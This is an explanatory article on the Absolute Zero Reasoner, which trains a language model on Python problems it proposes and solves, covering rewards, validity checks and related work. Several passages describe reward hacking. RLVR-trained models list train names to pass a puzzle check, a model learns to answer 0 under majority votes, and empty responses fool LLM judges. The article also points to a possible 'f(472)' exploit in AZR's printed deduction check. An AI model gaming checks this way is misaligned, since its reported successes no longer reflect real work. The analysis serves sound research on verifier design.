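# How the Absolute Zero Reasoner Trains Itself on Problems It Invents

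## What is the Absolute Zero Reasoner and why was it built?

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is a method for training a large language model to reason better by having it practise on programming problems it invents. The same model writes each problem as the *proposer* and tries to answer it as the *solver*. A Python interpreter, called the *code executor*, runs the proposed program to get the correct answer and checks the solver's answer against it. Training then uses the result as a reward to adjust the model in both roles.

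For a small invented example, suppose the proposer writes this program and picks 472 as the input:

```
def f(n):
    total = 0
    while n > 0:
        total = total + n % 10
        n = n // 10
    return total * 2
```

The solver sees the program and the number, but it cannot run anything. It has to work out on paper, so to speak, that the loop adds up the digits (4 + 7 + 2 = 13) and that the last line doubles the sum, which gives 26. Python then runs `f(472)`, gets 26 as well, and the solver earns its reward. A solver that forgot the doubling and answered 13 would miss out. The proposer never needed to know the answer. It only had to write a program that runs, so nobody has to prepare an answer key. (Predicting an output is one of three problem types. The other two are to find an input that gives a stated output, and to write the program from examples.)

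Zhao, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Absolute Zero*, a preprint released in May 2025 that later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The project came from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), both in Beijing, and Penn State in the United States. Andrew Zhao, a PhD student at Tsinghua, had the original idea.

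Most people outside the field heard of the Absolute Zero Reasoner only in January 2026, when Wired published *AI Models Are Starting to Learn by Asking Themselves Questions*. The article presents the method as a possible route past human teaching, and quotes Zilong Zheng, the BIGAI researcher who worked on it with Zhao, on where he hopes it could lead: "Once we have that it's kind of a way to reach superintelligence." The experiments used fairly small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and raised their scores on coding and mathematics tests. Wired also noted that the system so far works only on problems that a machine can easily check, which is its main restriction.

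### What people supply in ordinary training

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The resulting *base model* has learned a good deal of mathematics and programming, but it can't reliably work through a problem in steps. Developers have two main ways of improving it, which differ in how much human work they require.

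The older one is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Developers collect problems $x$, each with worked reasoning $c^\star$ and a correct answer $y^\star$. They then adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the model $\pi_\theta$ to raise $\log \pi_\theta(c^\star, y^\star \mid x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated solution. Somebody has to write the problems, reasoning and answers, or else take the solutions from a stronger model, which is called distillation.

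*Reinforcement learning* does without the demonstration. The model produces its own attempt and receives a number, the reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely in future. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) the number comes from an automatic check of the final answer, for instance whether it matches a stored solution or whether a program passes its tests. The quantity to maximise is the average reward over a dataset $D$ of problems with known answers:

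$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star)\sim D,\;\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\; r(y,y^\star)$$

The formula no longer includes the worked reasoning $c^\star$. The model has to produce its own reasoning, and only its final answer is checked.

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before applying RLVR. In the *zero setting*, they skip the first stage and apply RLVR directly to the base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach famous in January 2025 with its R1 work, and many open imitations followed. Despite its name, the zero setting still uses $D$. The zero-style models that Zhao and colleagues use for comparison were trained on collections of 2,000 to 484,000 problems.

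| Method | Starts from | Who supplies the problems | Who supplies worked reasoning | Who supplies the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Base model | People | People | People |
| RLVR after fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model | People | People, in the earlier stage | People |
| RLVR in the zero setting | Base model | People | Nobody | People |
| Absolute Zero | Base model | The model | Nobody | The environment (in AZR, Python) |

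The step in the last row gives the method its name. It concerns only what happens after pretraining, since the base model has already learned from a great deal of human writing before the loop starts. The preprint's abstract describes learning without "any external data", while the conference abstract of *Absolute Zero* has the more exact "any external human or distillation data".

### Two reasons for removing human problems

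The first reason for building the Absolute Zero Reasoner was concern about the supply of training problems. Experts need time to write good problems with trustworthy answers, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that people can keep producing enough of them as training grows. They compare this to pretraining, where developers already face a shortage of high-quality text.

This is a reasonable worry, though it's less pressing for small models. The paper's survey of related work cites a result in which RLVR with a single human-written example nearly matched RLVR with thousands. If that holds up, a developer who wants a modest improvement in a small model needs very few problems. Scarcity would become a problem later, once a model has mastered the easy material and needs a steady supply of problems that are hard for it. Few people can write those, and they have to keep writing harder ones as the model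 improves.

The second reason, which the paper presents as a hypothesis, is that problems written by people may have little left to teach AI systems if those systems come to surpass human intelligence. Zhao made a similar point to Wired, comparing the model to a child who first imitates parents and teachers, then has to ask their own questions, and may eventually overtake the people who taught them. The experiments don't test this hypothesis. The models involved were well short of the level at which human problems would stop being useful, and several of the rival models in the comparison were still learning from such problems. Even a model beyond human teaching might not be able to teach itself. That would depend on whether it could pose problems that stretch it, and whether something outside the model could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

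So the scarcity argument is the one that matters today. The superintelligence argument explains why the Absolute Zero Reasoner was designed to use no human-written problems, rather than just fewer of them.

### The general objective

Zhao and colleagues separate the general idea, which they call the Absolute Zero paradigm, from AZR, which they describe as their first implementation of it. In the paradigm, every problem and every answer come out of the same chain of steps:

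$$z\;\xrightarrow{\;\pi_\theta^{\text{propose}}\;}\;\tau\;\xrightarrow{\;f_e\;}\;(x,y^\star),\qquad x\;\xrightarrow{\;\pi_\theta^{\text{solve}}\;}\;y$$

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the combined reward for proposing and solving as high as possible, on average over many passes through the chain:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\, r_e^{\text{solve}}(y,y^\star)+r_e^{\text{propose}}(\tau,\pi_\theta)\Big]$$

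We can follow the digit-sum example through the chain from left to right. It starts with $z$, material that prompts the model to propose a task. In AZR this is mainly a handful of earlier problems from a growing store, the *task buffer*. Given $z$, the model in its proposer role produces a task $\tau$, here the program and the number 472. The environment $e$ then turns the task into a problem with a known answer, a step written $f_e$. In this example, Python runs the program, so $x$ is "what does this program return for 472?" and $y^\star$ is 26. The model in its solver role reads $x$ and gives an answer $y$.

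The solver's reward, $r_e^{\text{solve}}$, depends on whether $y$ agrees with $y^\star$. The proposer's reward, $r_e^{\text{propose}}$, measures how much the current model stands to learn from the task. It depends on $\pi_\theta$ because a task that once earned a high reward may earn none after the solver has mastered it. The coefficient $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of solving relative to proposing.

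This objective replaces the fixed dataset $D$ in the RLVR formula above with a stream of problems generated by the same parameters $\theta$ that solve them. Each update therefore changes both the model and the problems it will practise on next, so difficulty can rise with ability. But if the solver's reward were the only one, the easiest way to get a high score would be to propose trivial problems and answer them all correctly. The proposer's reward must be defined to prevent this.

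The formula leaves this definition and the choice of environment open. AZR uses Python for $e$ and a particular measure of learnability for $r_e^{\text{propose}}$. The Absolute Zero paper suggests that other versions could take their feedback from formal mathematics languages, simulated worlds, the web or the physical world. Python is an easy place to start because it can express a very wide range of problems and returns a definite answer with very little computation.

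### Where the idea comes from

Machines that set their own problems are much older than language models. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was building them in 1990, but those early systems could only pose questions about every detail of a future input, such as all the pixels of an image. A 1997 design was far more general. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) gives an example of a question it allowed: if this program runs until it executes a special interrupt action, will storage cell 15 contain the value 5? Two learning agents bet on the answer. The winner gained 1 and the loser lost 1, so each was rewarded for finding questions whose answers would surprise the other.

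Running the program settled the bet, and AZR uses Python in the same way. But the incentives differ. Schmidhuber's agents were opponents in a zero-sum game, so one could gain only when the other was wrong. AZR's proposer and solver are the same model, and the proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always fails.

Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011) turned the idea into a search procedure. PowerPlay repeatedly looks for a new task paired with a modified solver, and accepts the pair only if it can show that the old solver fails the task, that the new solver succeeds, and that the new solver can still do everything the old one could. It favours pairs that are quick to find and check, so the tasks tend to be the simplest ones the current solver cannot yet solve. In its strict form, PowerPlay guarantees that the solver does not forget how to do earlier tasks, which AZR does not guarantee,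 but it has to test each new solver against those tasks.

The same paper briefly describes an agent that generates input-output pairs and has to predict each output from its input. Schmidhuber argues that such an agent would be driven towards pairs that it cannot predict at first but can soon learn to. This is close to the digit-sum example. He acknowledged that researchers still had to establish when self-made tasks speed up the solving of tasks from outside. The same question applies to AZR, because its developers judge it by tests that other people wrote.

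The most famous success of self-play came from board games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules and started from random play. It overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times without losing. AlphaZero shows that a system can become very strong without human examples when its results can be judged reliably. But it never had to choose its problems. Each copy learned a single game (chess, shogi or Go), and because it played against itself, its opponent improved as it did. Reasoning problems have no such opponent, so in AZR the proposer has to make the problems harder over time, while Python takes the place of the game's rules in judging results.

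For that division of labour the nearest ancestor is asymmetric self-play. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split one agent into two "minds" called Alice and Bob. Alice moves around an environment for a while and stops, and Bob then has to undo what she did, or repeat it from the same starting point. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

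$$R_B=-\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A=\gamma\max(0,\; t_B-t_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is just a scaling factor. Bob wants to be quick. Alice gains when Bob is slow, but she pays for her own steps. When Bob fails altogether, the rules set $t_B$ to whatever remains of the episode, $t_{\text{Max}}-t_A$, which leaves Alice with $\gamma(t_{\text{Max}}-2t_A)$ as long as that is positive. So among the tasks that defeat Bob, she does best with the shortest. Her ideal is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, and once he learns it she has to move on.

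A toy experiment shows why it matters that Alice learns too. In a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because she rarely wandered far enough to set him a long trip. An Alice who trained on the reward above began with easy tasks and kept making them harder. Alice also proposes a task by doing it, which shows that the goal state can be reached. AZR gets a similar assurance by running each program in Python before the solver sees it, which produces an answer to the problem.

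Sukhbaatar and colleagues in turn named earlier work by Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer as the closest to their own, and Zhao and Zheng credited both Oudeyer and Schmidhuber when they spoke to Wired. Another system, Minimo, applied self-set problems to abstract reasoning before AZR did. In 2024, it trained one agent to make conjectures in formal mathematics and another to prove them.

"Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data" claims to be the first work to use self-play to draw long chains of written reasoning from a language model to improve its reasoning. It also claims to be the first to build the problems from Python programs, inputs and outputs, so that running the code can supply the reward for RLVR.

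## What problems does the model set itself, and how does running code check them?

AZR builds every problem from a *triplet* $(p, i, o)$ of a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input, so that $o = p(i)$. For example, the digit-summing program above returns 26 for the input 472. To turn a triplet into a problem, AZR leaves out one part and asks the solver to supply it. *Deduction* problems leave out the output, *abduction* problems leave out the input, and *induction* problems leave out the program. The terms come from logic, where they name three kinds of reasoning.

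| Type | The proposer writes | Python adds | The solver sees | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program $p$ and an input $i$ | The output $o$ | $p$ and $i$ | A value equal to $o$ |
| Abduction | A program $p$ and an input $i$ | The output $o$ | $p$ and $o$ | Any input that $p$ turns into $o$ |
| Induction | Several inputs for an existing program, and a message | An output for each input | Half of the input-output pairs, and the message | A program that gives the right output for every pair, hidden ones included |

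### One program, three problems

The digit program adds up a number's digits in a loop that runs only while the number is above zero, then doubles the sum. The deduction problem already worked through asks for its output on 472, which is 26. Python compares answers by value rather than by how the solver wrote them, so 26.0 would also pass, and the set {1, 2} matches {2, 1}.

For abduction, the proposer again writes a program and an input for Python to run, but the solver gets the program and the output, 26, and has to find an input that produces it. The program's last step is doubling, so the digits must add up to 13, and 49, 94, 472 and 1390 all work. AZR accepts any of them because it runs the program on the solver's input and compares the result with 26. Many programs give the same output for different inputs, so if AZR accepted only the proposer's input, 472, it would mark correct answers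 wrong.

*Absolute Zero* includes a real example. The program searches a list for consecutive numbers that add up to a target, and the solver has to find a list and a target that make it return 1. The solver guesses an input, traces the program without running it, and guesses again if the result is wrong. It eventually arrives at the list [2, −1, 1] with a target of 1, which makes the program return 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the answer still counts.

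The proposer's instructions for deduction and abduction are nearly identical. In the printed versions, Zhao and colleagues seem to have swapped the difficulty criteria, so the deduction prompt requires an input that is hard to predict and the abduction prompt requires an output that is hard to predict. This probably does little harm, because both prompts yield a program and an input, which can be used for either type of problem.

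Induction starts differently. The proposer doesn't write a program but receives one from the store of earlier deduction and abduction problems. It writes a set of inputs for that program (ten, in the paper's example) and a short message to the solver, and Python computes the outputs. For the digit program, the ten pairs might be these:

| Shown to the solver | Hidden |
|---|---|
| 472 → 26 | 0 → 0 |
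| 5 → 10 | 7001 → 16 |
| 30 → 6 | 123456 → 42 |
| 1999 → 56 | 64 → 20 |
| 88 → 32 | −8 → 0 |

Suppose the message is "Look at the digits." The solver might sensibly write a one-line program that turns the number into text, adds up the digits and doubles the sum. That program fits all five pairs on the left and the first four on the right, but it fails on −8. The original program returns 0 because its loop never starts for a negative number, while the one-line version crashes when it tries to read the minus sign as a digit. The solver gets no reward if even one pair is wrong, since the paper's rule requires the right output for every pair.

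### Why induction needs a message and hidden pairs

Infinitely many functions fit any five input-output pairs, so five examples can't identify the program that produced them. The message is included to narrow the choice.

The message narrows the choice of rules much more in some problems than in others. One induction problem in *Absolute Zero* uses a program that replaces each number in a list according to a fixed table (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, and so on up to 4) and then adds up the results. A solver who already suspects a sum of replaced numbers can turn the five visible pairs into five equations with five unknowns, which have exactly one solution. But the message gives no hint of such a sum. It describes the function only as taking a list of integers and returning one integer, and then asks for the rule. In another printed problem, the message describes the entire program in English: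 sort the list, multiply the element at index $i$ by $n-i$, and add up the products.

AZR's only constraint on the message is an instruction to the proposer not to include the code itself. An induction problem may therefore require the solver to discover a rule, or to do little more than translate a sentence into Python.

The hidden pairs guard against memorising. If the solver could see everything that the check would use, this answer would earn full marks:

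```
def f(n):
    return {472: 26, 5: 10, 30: 6, 1999: 56, 88: 32}[n]
```

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains to show that models do take this route when a check allows it. Each puzzle describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule, such as that trains with a red car go east. A simple check tests only whether the rule gives every listed train the right label. Some models trained with RLVR, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, passed this check by listing the eastbound trains by name. GPT-5-mini did so 0 times at its low reasoning setting, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. The models trained without RLVR never did.

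Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model with different checks. The copy trained on the simple check increasingly learned to pass it without finding the rule. The other copy's check renamed all the trains before testing the answer, which made a list of the old names useless. That copy did not develop the shortcut.

AZR's hidden pairs do a similar job with fresh inputs. But the protection is only as good as those inputs, which come from the same model that will solve the problem. If the proposer in the digit example had left out −8, the one-line answer would have passed, even though it is a different program from the original. The check shows that two programs agree on ten inputs, which doesn't prove they are the same.

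### What a proposal has to pass

AZR accepts a proposal as a problem only if it passes three tests. The first checks that the program works. Python runs it on the proposed input, and AZR discards the proposal if the program raises an error or returns nothing. Otherwise, AZR keeps the result as the output $o$. In an induction proposal, the program must produce a valid output for every input.

AZR also rejects programs that use certain Python modules. The printed list has fifteen entries, which seem to serve different purposes. Some, such as `subprocess` and `os.environ`, give a program access to the machine it runs on, which is risky when a model wrote the code. Others, such as `random`, `time` and `datetime`, would make the output depend on chance or the clock. The list also includes `hashlib` and `bcrypt`. Zhao and colleagues don't explain these two entries, but a likely reason is that they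 scramble data so thoroughly that nobody could predict the result on paper or work backwards from it. The proposer's prompt includes the list and bans the words in any form, even in comments, so a variable named `time` technically breaks the rules.

The last test is for *determinism*, which means that a program always returns the same output for the same input. *Absolute Zero* defines this for all inputs and any number of runs. Nobody can test that directly, so AZR runs the program twice on the proposed input and checks that the outputs agree. It stops at two runs because more would take more computing time.

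Two runs catch some things and miss others. Suppose a program returns its possible outputs with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots$ Then the chance that two independent runs agree is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_k q_k^2$$

A program that returns heads or tails with equal probability would pass the test half the time, and one that gives a different result once in a hundred runs would pass about 98% of the time. The ban on `random` should remove most of these programs, but Python's `secrets` module can also produce random numbers and is not on the printed list. The test also wrongly rejects a program that returns the special value "not a number", however predictable the program is, because Python treats that value as unequal to itself.

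Zhao and colleagues exclude random programs because they would make the answer check meaningless. If a program returns a random number from 1 to 6, "what does it return?" has no right answer, and the solver's reward would depend on luck. For a fair check, the solver would have to predict the whole distribution of outputs, and the system would need a way to score that prediction. The researchers chose to keep the check simple, but hope to include random programs in future versions.

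Their own Sudoku demonstration shows how badly the simple check would cope. They wrote a program that takes a completed Sudoku grid, blanks out 51 of the 81 cells at random and returns what is left. Then they gave a trained model a partly blank grid as the output and asked for the input, which amounts to asking it to solve the puzzle. The model answered with a completed grid. But there are about $1.4\times10^{22}$ ways to choose 51 cells out of 81, so running the program on even a perfect solution would almost never reproduce the same blanks. AZR's abduction check would reject the right answer practically every time. (The program could not have entered training in any case, since it imports `random`.)

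### Where the right answer comes from

Python has already produced the answer to any proposal that passes these tests. Writing a long chain of operations is much easier than working out the result without running the code, so the model can write a program whose output it would get wrong on every attempt, and the stored answer will still be right. The proposer's reward determines whether such a problem is worth posing. Running the program also guarantees that an abduction problem has at least one solution, the proposer's own input, even if finding any solution is very hard. Every induction problem has at least one solution because the original program fits all the pairs.

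Self-training systems without an executor need another source of answers. A common method is the *majority vote*, which *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used for training. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. This works on any question with a short final answer. But if the model usually makes the same mistake, training rewards the mistake. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says more generally that consensus provides "no independent guarantee of correctness".

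A model that writes its own questions can produce many invalid ones, as R-Zero did. R-Zero resembles AZR in having a questioner and a solver, which start as copies of one model, but the questions are mathematics problems in ordinary language and the answers come from majority votes. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether they made sense. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, where the rest had faults such as missing conditions or contradictory assumptions.

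R-Zero's quality filter made this worse. To select moderately difficult problems, the filter keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree. Only 27.64% of the questions it kept in round five were valid, probably because a question with a missing condition also splits the answers and so looks like a moderately hard one from the votes alone.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the invalid questions hurt training. They had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 invalid questions in a training set of 1,273. The same base model averaged 49.91 on seven mathematics tests after training on the repaired set, against 46.54 after training on the original. This is good evidence that invalid questions were part of the problem. They may not have been the whole problem, since R-Zero also kept generating the same few kinds of question in different words.

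AZR's problems can't be invalid in this way, because a program that has run on an input has an output, and no missing condition can make it ambiguous. But running the code doesn't prevent repetition, since the hundredth variation on the digit program will pass the check as easily as the first.

Majority voting can also reward wrong answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards learned to answer 0 to unrelated questions. On one about preparing a sugar solution, its written reasoning reached the correct figure of 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. Because every attempt gave 0, each one matched the majority and earned the full reward.

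Majority votes can still be useful for training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the changes that training with true answers and training with majority votes would make to five models. Averaged over a large batch of problems, the two kinds of label pushed the models in almost the same direction. Wrong votes on different problems generally push in different directions, so the errors cancel. The overall direction stayed much the same when the researchers flipped 30% of the true labels at random, but not when they flipped the same share by a rule that applied to every problem.

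So the damage depends more on whether the wrong labels share the same error than on how many there are. A model that answers 0 to everything is a clear case of shared error. Wilson and colleagues also took their problems from an existing collection, whereas a model that writes its own could drift towards questions on which its votes are wrong in the same way. Even under their favourable conditions, the model trained on true answers performed better.

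Another option is to have a second language model judge the answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that responses with no content can fool many such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 4. This is also a shared error, because a trick that works on one problem will often work on the next, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such tricks. Zhao and colleagues cite the hacking of learned reward models as one reason to take rewards from a real environment.

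### What running the code cannot settle

Python's result does not depend on the model's answer, but the software that checks the answer against that result can still contain mistakes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined how ordinary mistakes in such checks let wrong answers through. For example, a check might accept the first number in a response, or treat printed text as proof that a program works. The paper recommends testing the check with deliberately awkward answers before training starts, because the model will otherwise learn to exploit the gaps.

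AZR's check for deduction, as printed in the paper, appears to have a gap like this. It loads the program, evaluates the solver's answer as a Python expression and compares the result with the stored output. If the check runs exactly as printed, a solver could answer `f(472)`, Python would compute 26, and the solver would earn its reward without reasoning. *Absolute Zero* reports no such case, and the released software may well prevent it. A simple fix would be to accept only plain values, not expressions that Python has to compute.

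The determinism test has a subtler weakness. Consider this program, with the input "red green blue":

```
def f(text):
    return "-".join(set(text.split()))
```

It splits the text into words, puts them into a set and joins them with hyphens. According to an article on LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Python goes through a set in an order that depends on the items' *hash values*, numbers it computes from their contents. Python includes a random value when it computes the hash of a string. String hashes therefore stay the same within one Python process but are unpredictable from one launch to the next, according to a copy of the Python documentation hosted by the software company Nexedi.

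AZR's printed determinism test calls the program twice within a single process. A program that returns "green-red-blue" both times would pass, even if it might return "blue-green-red" in a new process. This is an inference from the printed code and the way Python works, and Zhao and colleagues don't report seeing it happen.

If such a program did get through, the stored answer to the deduction problem would be one of six possible orders, and the solver couldn't tell which from the code. Some guesses would still be right, so the problem would look hard but solvable, the kind the proposer is rewarded for. In the abduction version, even the proposer's own input could fail if AZR checked it in a new process. Running the second call in a separate process with a new random seed would catch most of these programs. Developers can also fix the seed, using a setting that mod_wsgi's *WSGIPythonHashSeed*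 describes for Python on web servers. That would make the output repeatable, but the solver still couldn't work it out from the code.

Calling the program twice in the same process has the advantage of catching a program that returns a count of how often it has run. Such a program returns 1 and then 2, so the test rejects it. In two separate processes, it would return 1 both times and pass.

Running a program also shows only what it does, which may not be what the proposer intended. One abduction proposal in *Absolute Zero* comes with a plan to rebuild a matrix from a jumbled list and then recover the list. The program runs and passes, but it uses only the number of values in the list, so a solver can reproduce the printed output with any list of 20 elements. The problem is valid and the right answer is correct, but the problem isn't the one the proposer set out to write.

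The largest gap is that AZR checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. In the induction problem whose message gives away the whole program (sort the list, multiply, add up), the solver first uses the wrong multipliers, gets 10 where the correct output is 20, and suspects an error in the examples. It then writes a correct program. When verifying it, the solver uses another set of wrong multipliers that happen to give 20, then changes two of the five given outputs from 17 and 5 to 13 and 0, although the given outputs were correct. *Absolute Zero* presents the example as the model confirming that its program passes every case, which overstates what the model did. Because the final program does the same thing as the original, a check on the answer would reward the whole response, including the faulty reasoning.

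In a worse deduction example, from the smaller Llama model, the program tests whether a word begins with "code", and the input is "cookie". The model's reasoning introduces a made-up word, "codecandide", and concludes that the test succeeds and the program outputs True. The model then answers False, which is correct. With only two possible answers, random guessing would be right about half the time.

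A correct answer is more likely to come from bad reasoning when it is easy to be right by accident. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared answers with the reasoning behind them and found that in mathematics a right answer very rarely came from invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers. When models had to choose the better of two responses, they often chose correctly for bad reasons. AZR's problems include both kinds. A program that returns True or False tests the solver's reasoning much less than one that returns a long list, but a correct answer earns the same reward for either.

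Even in mathematics, the rare cases may add up. *PRIME* (2026) trained models with either a reward for a correct final answer alone or one that also required valid reasoning. Checking the reasoning raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 37.12% to 41.70%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 43.15% to 47.07%. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found more mixed results across 40 kinds of puzzle. On some, such as advanced geometry, rewarding answers alone tended to produce concrete steps that an outsider could check and that the answer depended on, but it doesn't guarantee such steps.

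AZR could probably gain from checking the reasoning as well, but Python can't check reasoning written in ordinary language. *PRIME* used another language model, with 120 billion parameters, as its checker. Adding one to AZR would bring back the learned judge, and training would then reward the solver for writing whatever that judge rates highly.

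## What happens in one training step?

In each training step, the model writes 192 proposals, 64 for each problem type. Python turns the valid proposals into problems, and the model answers them. Every proposal and answer gets a reward, and the step ends with one adjustment to the model's parameters. A full run has 500 steps. *Absolute Zero* sets out the procedure as Algorithm 1, which begins with a preparatory stage called seeding.

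### Seeding

The proposer writes new problems after looking at old ones, and at the start there are none. Zhao and Wu's team therefore supplied a single triplet, built on the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

```
def f(x):
    return x
```

The base model sees this triplet along with the usual proposer instructions and writes its own programs and inputs. Python runs them, and AZR puts the valid ones in a seed buffer. Later prompts draw up to six examples from that buffer, so the identity function is needed only while the buffer is empty. Seeding continues until there are 256 triplets, four times the batch size of 64.

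The deduction and abduction buffers both start as copies of this set. To fill the induction buffer, the model takes programs from the seed set and writes inputs and messages for them until it has 256 valid induction problems. The model's parameters don't change during seeding, so the untrained base model does all of this.

*Absolute Zero* says the base model could start the loop without even the identity function. The researchers included it to show that developers can choose the starting material, such as an existing collection of harder programs. It is plausible that the model could start without the identity function, which gives it almost no idea of what a good problem looks like. The model gets far more guidance from the proposer's instructions, which specify the format, list the banned modules and ask for difficult problems. People wrote those instructions, so AZR starts with human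 advice on how to write problems, even though it has practically no human-written problems to start from.

### Proposing and storing

For each deduction proposal, AZR picks six past triplets at random from the deduction buffer, shows them to the model and asks for something different. This is meant to promote variety, since the model might otherwise closely copy the examples. Abduction works the same way with its own buffer.

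Every stored triplet has the same chance of selection, whatever its age. If all proposals were valid, a buffer would hold $256+64t$ triplets after $t$ steps, and the share left over from seeding would be

$$\frac{256}{256+64t}=\frac{4}{4+t}$$

That is half after four steps and less than 4% after 100, so the base model's early efforts soon have little influence. But the examples also lag behind the model. At step 400, the average example dates from around step 200, when the model was presumably weaker. For the problems to keep getting harder, the proposer's reward has to be the main incentive, because the examples mostly show the kinds of problems the model proposed earlier in training.

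AZR stores every valid problem, including those that earn the proposer no reward because they are too easy or too hard. This keeps the buffers varied, but the proposer may later see these zero-reward problems as examples. The hyperparameters include a limit of 16,384 programs. If that limit applies to each buffer separately and every proposal is valid, a buffer would fill up after 252 steps, about halfway through a run.

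For an induction proposal, AZR picks a program at random from the combined deduction and abduction buffers. It could therefore use the digit-summing program in a deduction problem at step 20, reuse it in an induction problem at step 90 with ten new inputs, and reuse it again later with a different message.

Induction therefore depends on the other two types. The induction proposer never adds a program to the stock, so if the deduction and abduction proposers keep writing similar programs, the induction problems will be similar too. The induction proposer also doesn't see past induction problems, so the induction buffer serves only as a reserve of problems for the solver.

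### Solving, and what it costs

The solver needs 64 problems of each type, but some proposals fail the validity tests. If 52 of the 64 deduction proposals pass, AZR gives the solver those 52 and fills the other 12 places with old problems picked at random from the deduction buffer. *Absolute Zero* gives stable training as the reason for this rule. Without it, the solver would have very few problems to practise on in a step where the proposer did badly.

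As a side effect, the rule also makes the solver review old problems. These only fill places left by the proposer's mistakes, so the solver reviews fewer of them as the proposer becomes more reliable, and would review none if the proposer never failed.

Before rewarding a proposal, AZR measures how hard the problem is for the current model. The solver attempts each valid new problem eight times, and AZR records the success rate. The attempts can differ because the model picks its words at random according to its own probabilities (a sampling temperature of 1.0). The solver also produces separate answers for training, one per problem.

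| Responses in one step | Per problem type | All three types | Used in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 64 | 192 | 192 |
| Attempts to measure difficulty | Up to 512 | Up to 1,536 | 0 |
| Answers for training | 64 | 192 | 192 |
| Total | Up to 640 | Up to 1,920 | 384 |

The 1,536 attempts are a maximum, because invalid proposals get none. If only three quarters of the proposals were valid, there would be 1,152. Even so, most of the text that the model writes during training serves only to measure difficulty. At the maximum it is 80% of the responses, or 768,000 attempts over a full run. (The total assumes that AZR samples the training answers separately. If it reused one of the eight attempts, the maximum would fall to 1,728.)

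These figures follow from the settings in the paper. The update size is also consistent with a copy of AZR's launch file, possibly modified, that the Hugging Face user hjkim00 uploaded as part of another project. The file calculates the update batch by multiplying the basic batch size by the number of problem types, then doubling the result if the proposer is being trained. With a basic batch size of 64, three problem types and the proposer in training, the update batch is 384.

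Generating all this text takes time. A single response can run to 8,096 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, though most responses are presumably much shorter. Zhao's team used clusters of A800s, Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. Lucy Wingard, who wrote up a small attempt to replicate AZR, says that according to the original paper, training a model with 7 billion parameters took about 60 hours on four A800s. If those 60 hours cover all 500 steps, each step took about seven minutes.

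An ordinary RLVR run on a fixed collection of problems doesn't have to write or grade new ones. Working without human problem-writers therefore takes extra computation, and AZR uses most of it to find out which of its own problems are worth having.

### The reward for each response

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's is the learnability reward, which is 1 minus the success rate, or 0 if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. AZR then combines these with penalties for bad formatting:

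$$R=\begin{cases} r_{\text{role}} & \text{if the response is passable}\\ -0.5 & \text{if it is wrong but well formatted}\\ -1 & \text{if it has formatting errors}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{role}}$ is the basic reward for whichever role the model is playing. The required format, borrowed from DeepSeek's R1, puts the reasoning between one pair of markers and the final answer between another, so that the software can find the answer to check. For proposals, *Absolute Zero* counts a response as well formatted only if it also yields a valid problem. A program that crashes is therefore a formatting error, even if all the markers are in place.

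| Role | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Correct answer in the right format | 1 |
| Solver | Wrong answer in the right format | −0.5 |
| Solver | Formatting error | −1 |
| Proposer | Valid problem, solved in 1 to 7 of 8 attempts | 0.875 down to 0.125 |
| Proposer | Valid problem, solved in 0 or 8 of 8 attempts | 0 |
| Proposer | Invalid problem or formatting error | −1 |

The gap between −1 and 0 trains the proposer to write working programs even before it can write useful ones. This matters most early on, when a small model may struggle to produce a valid proposal.

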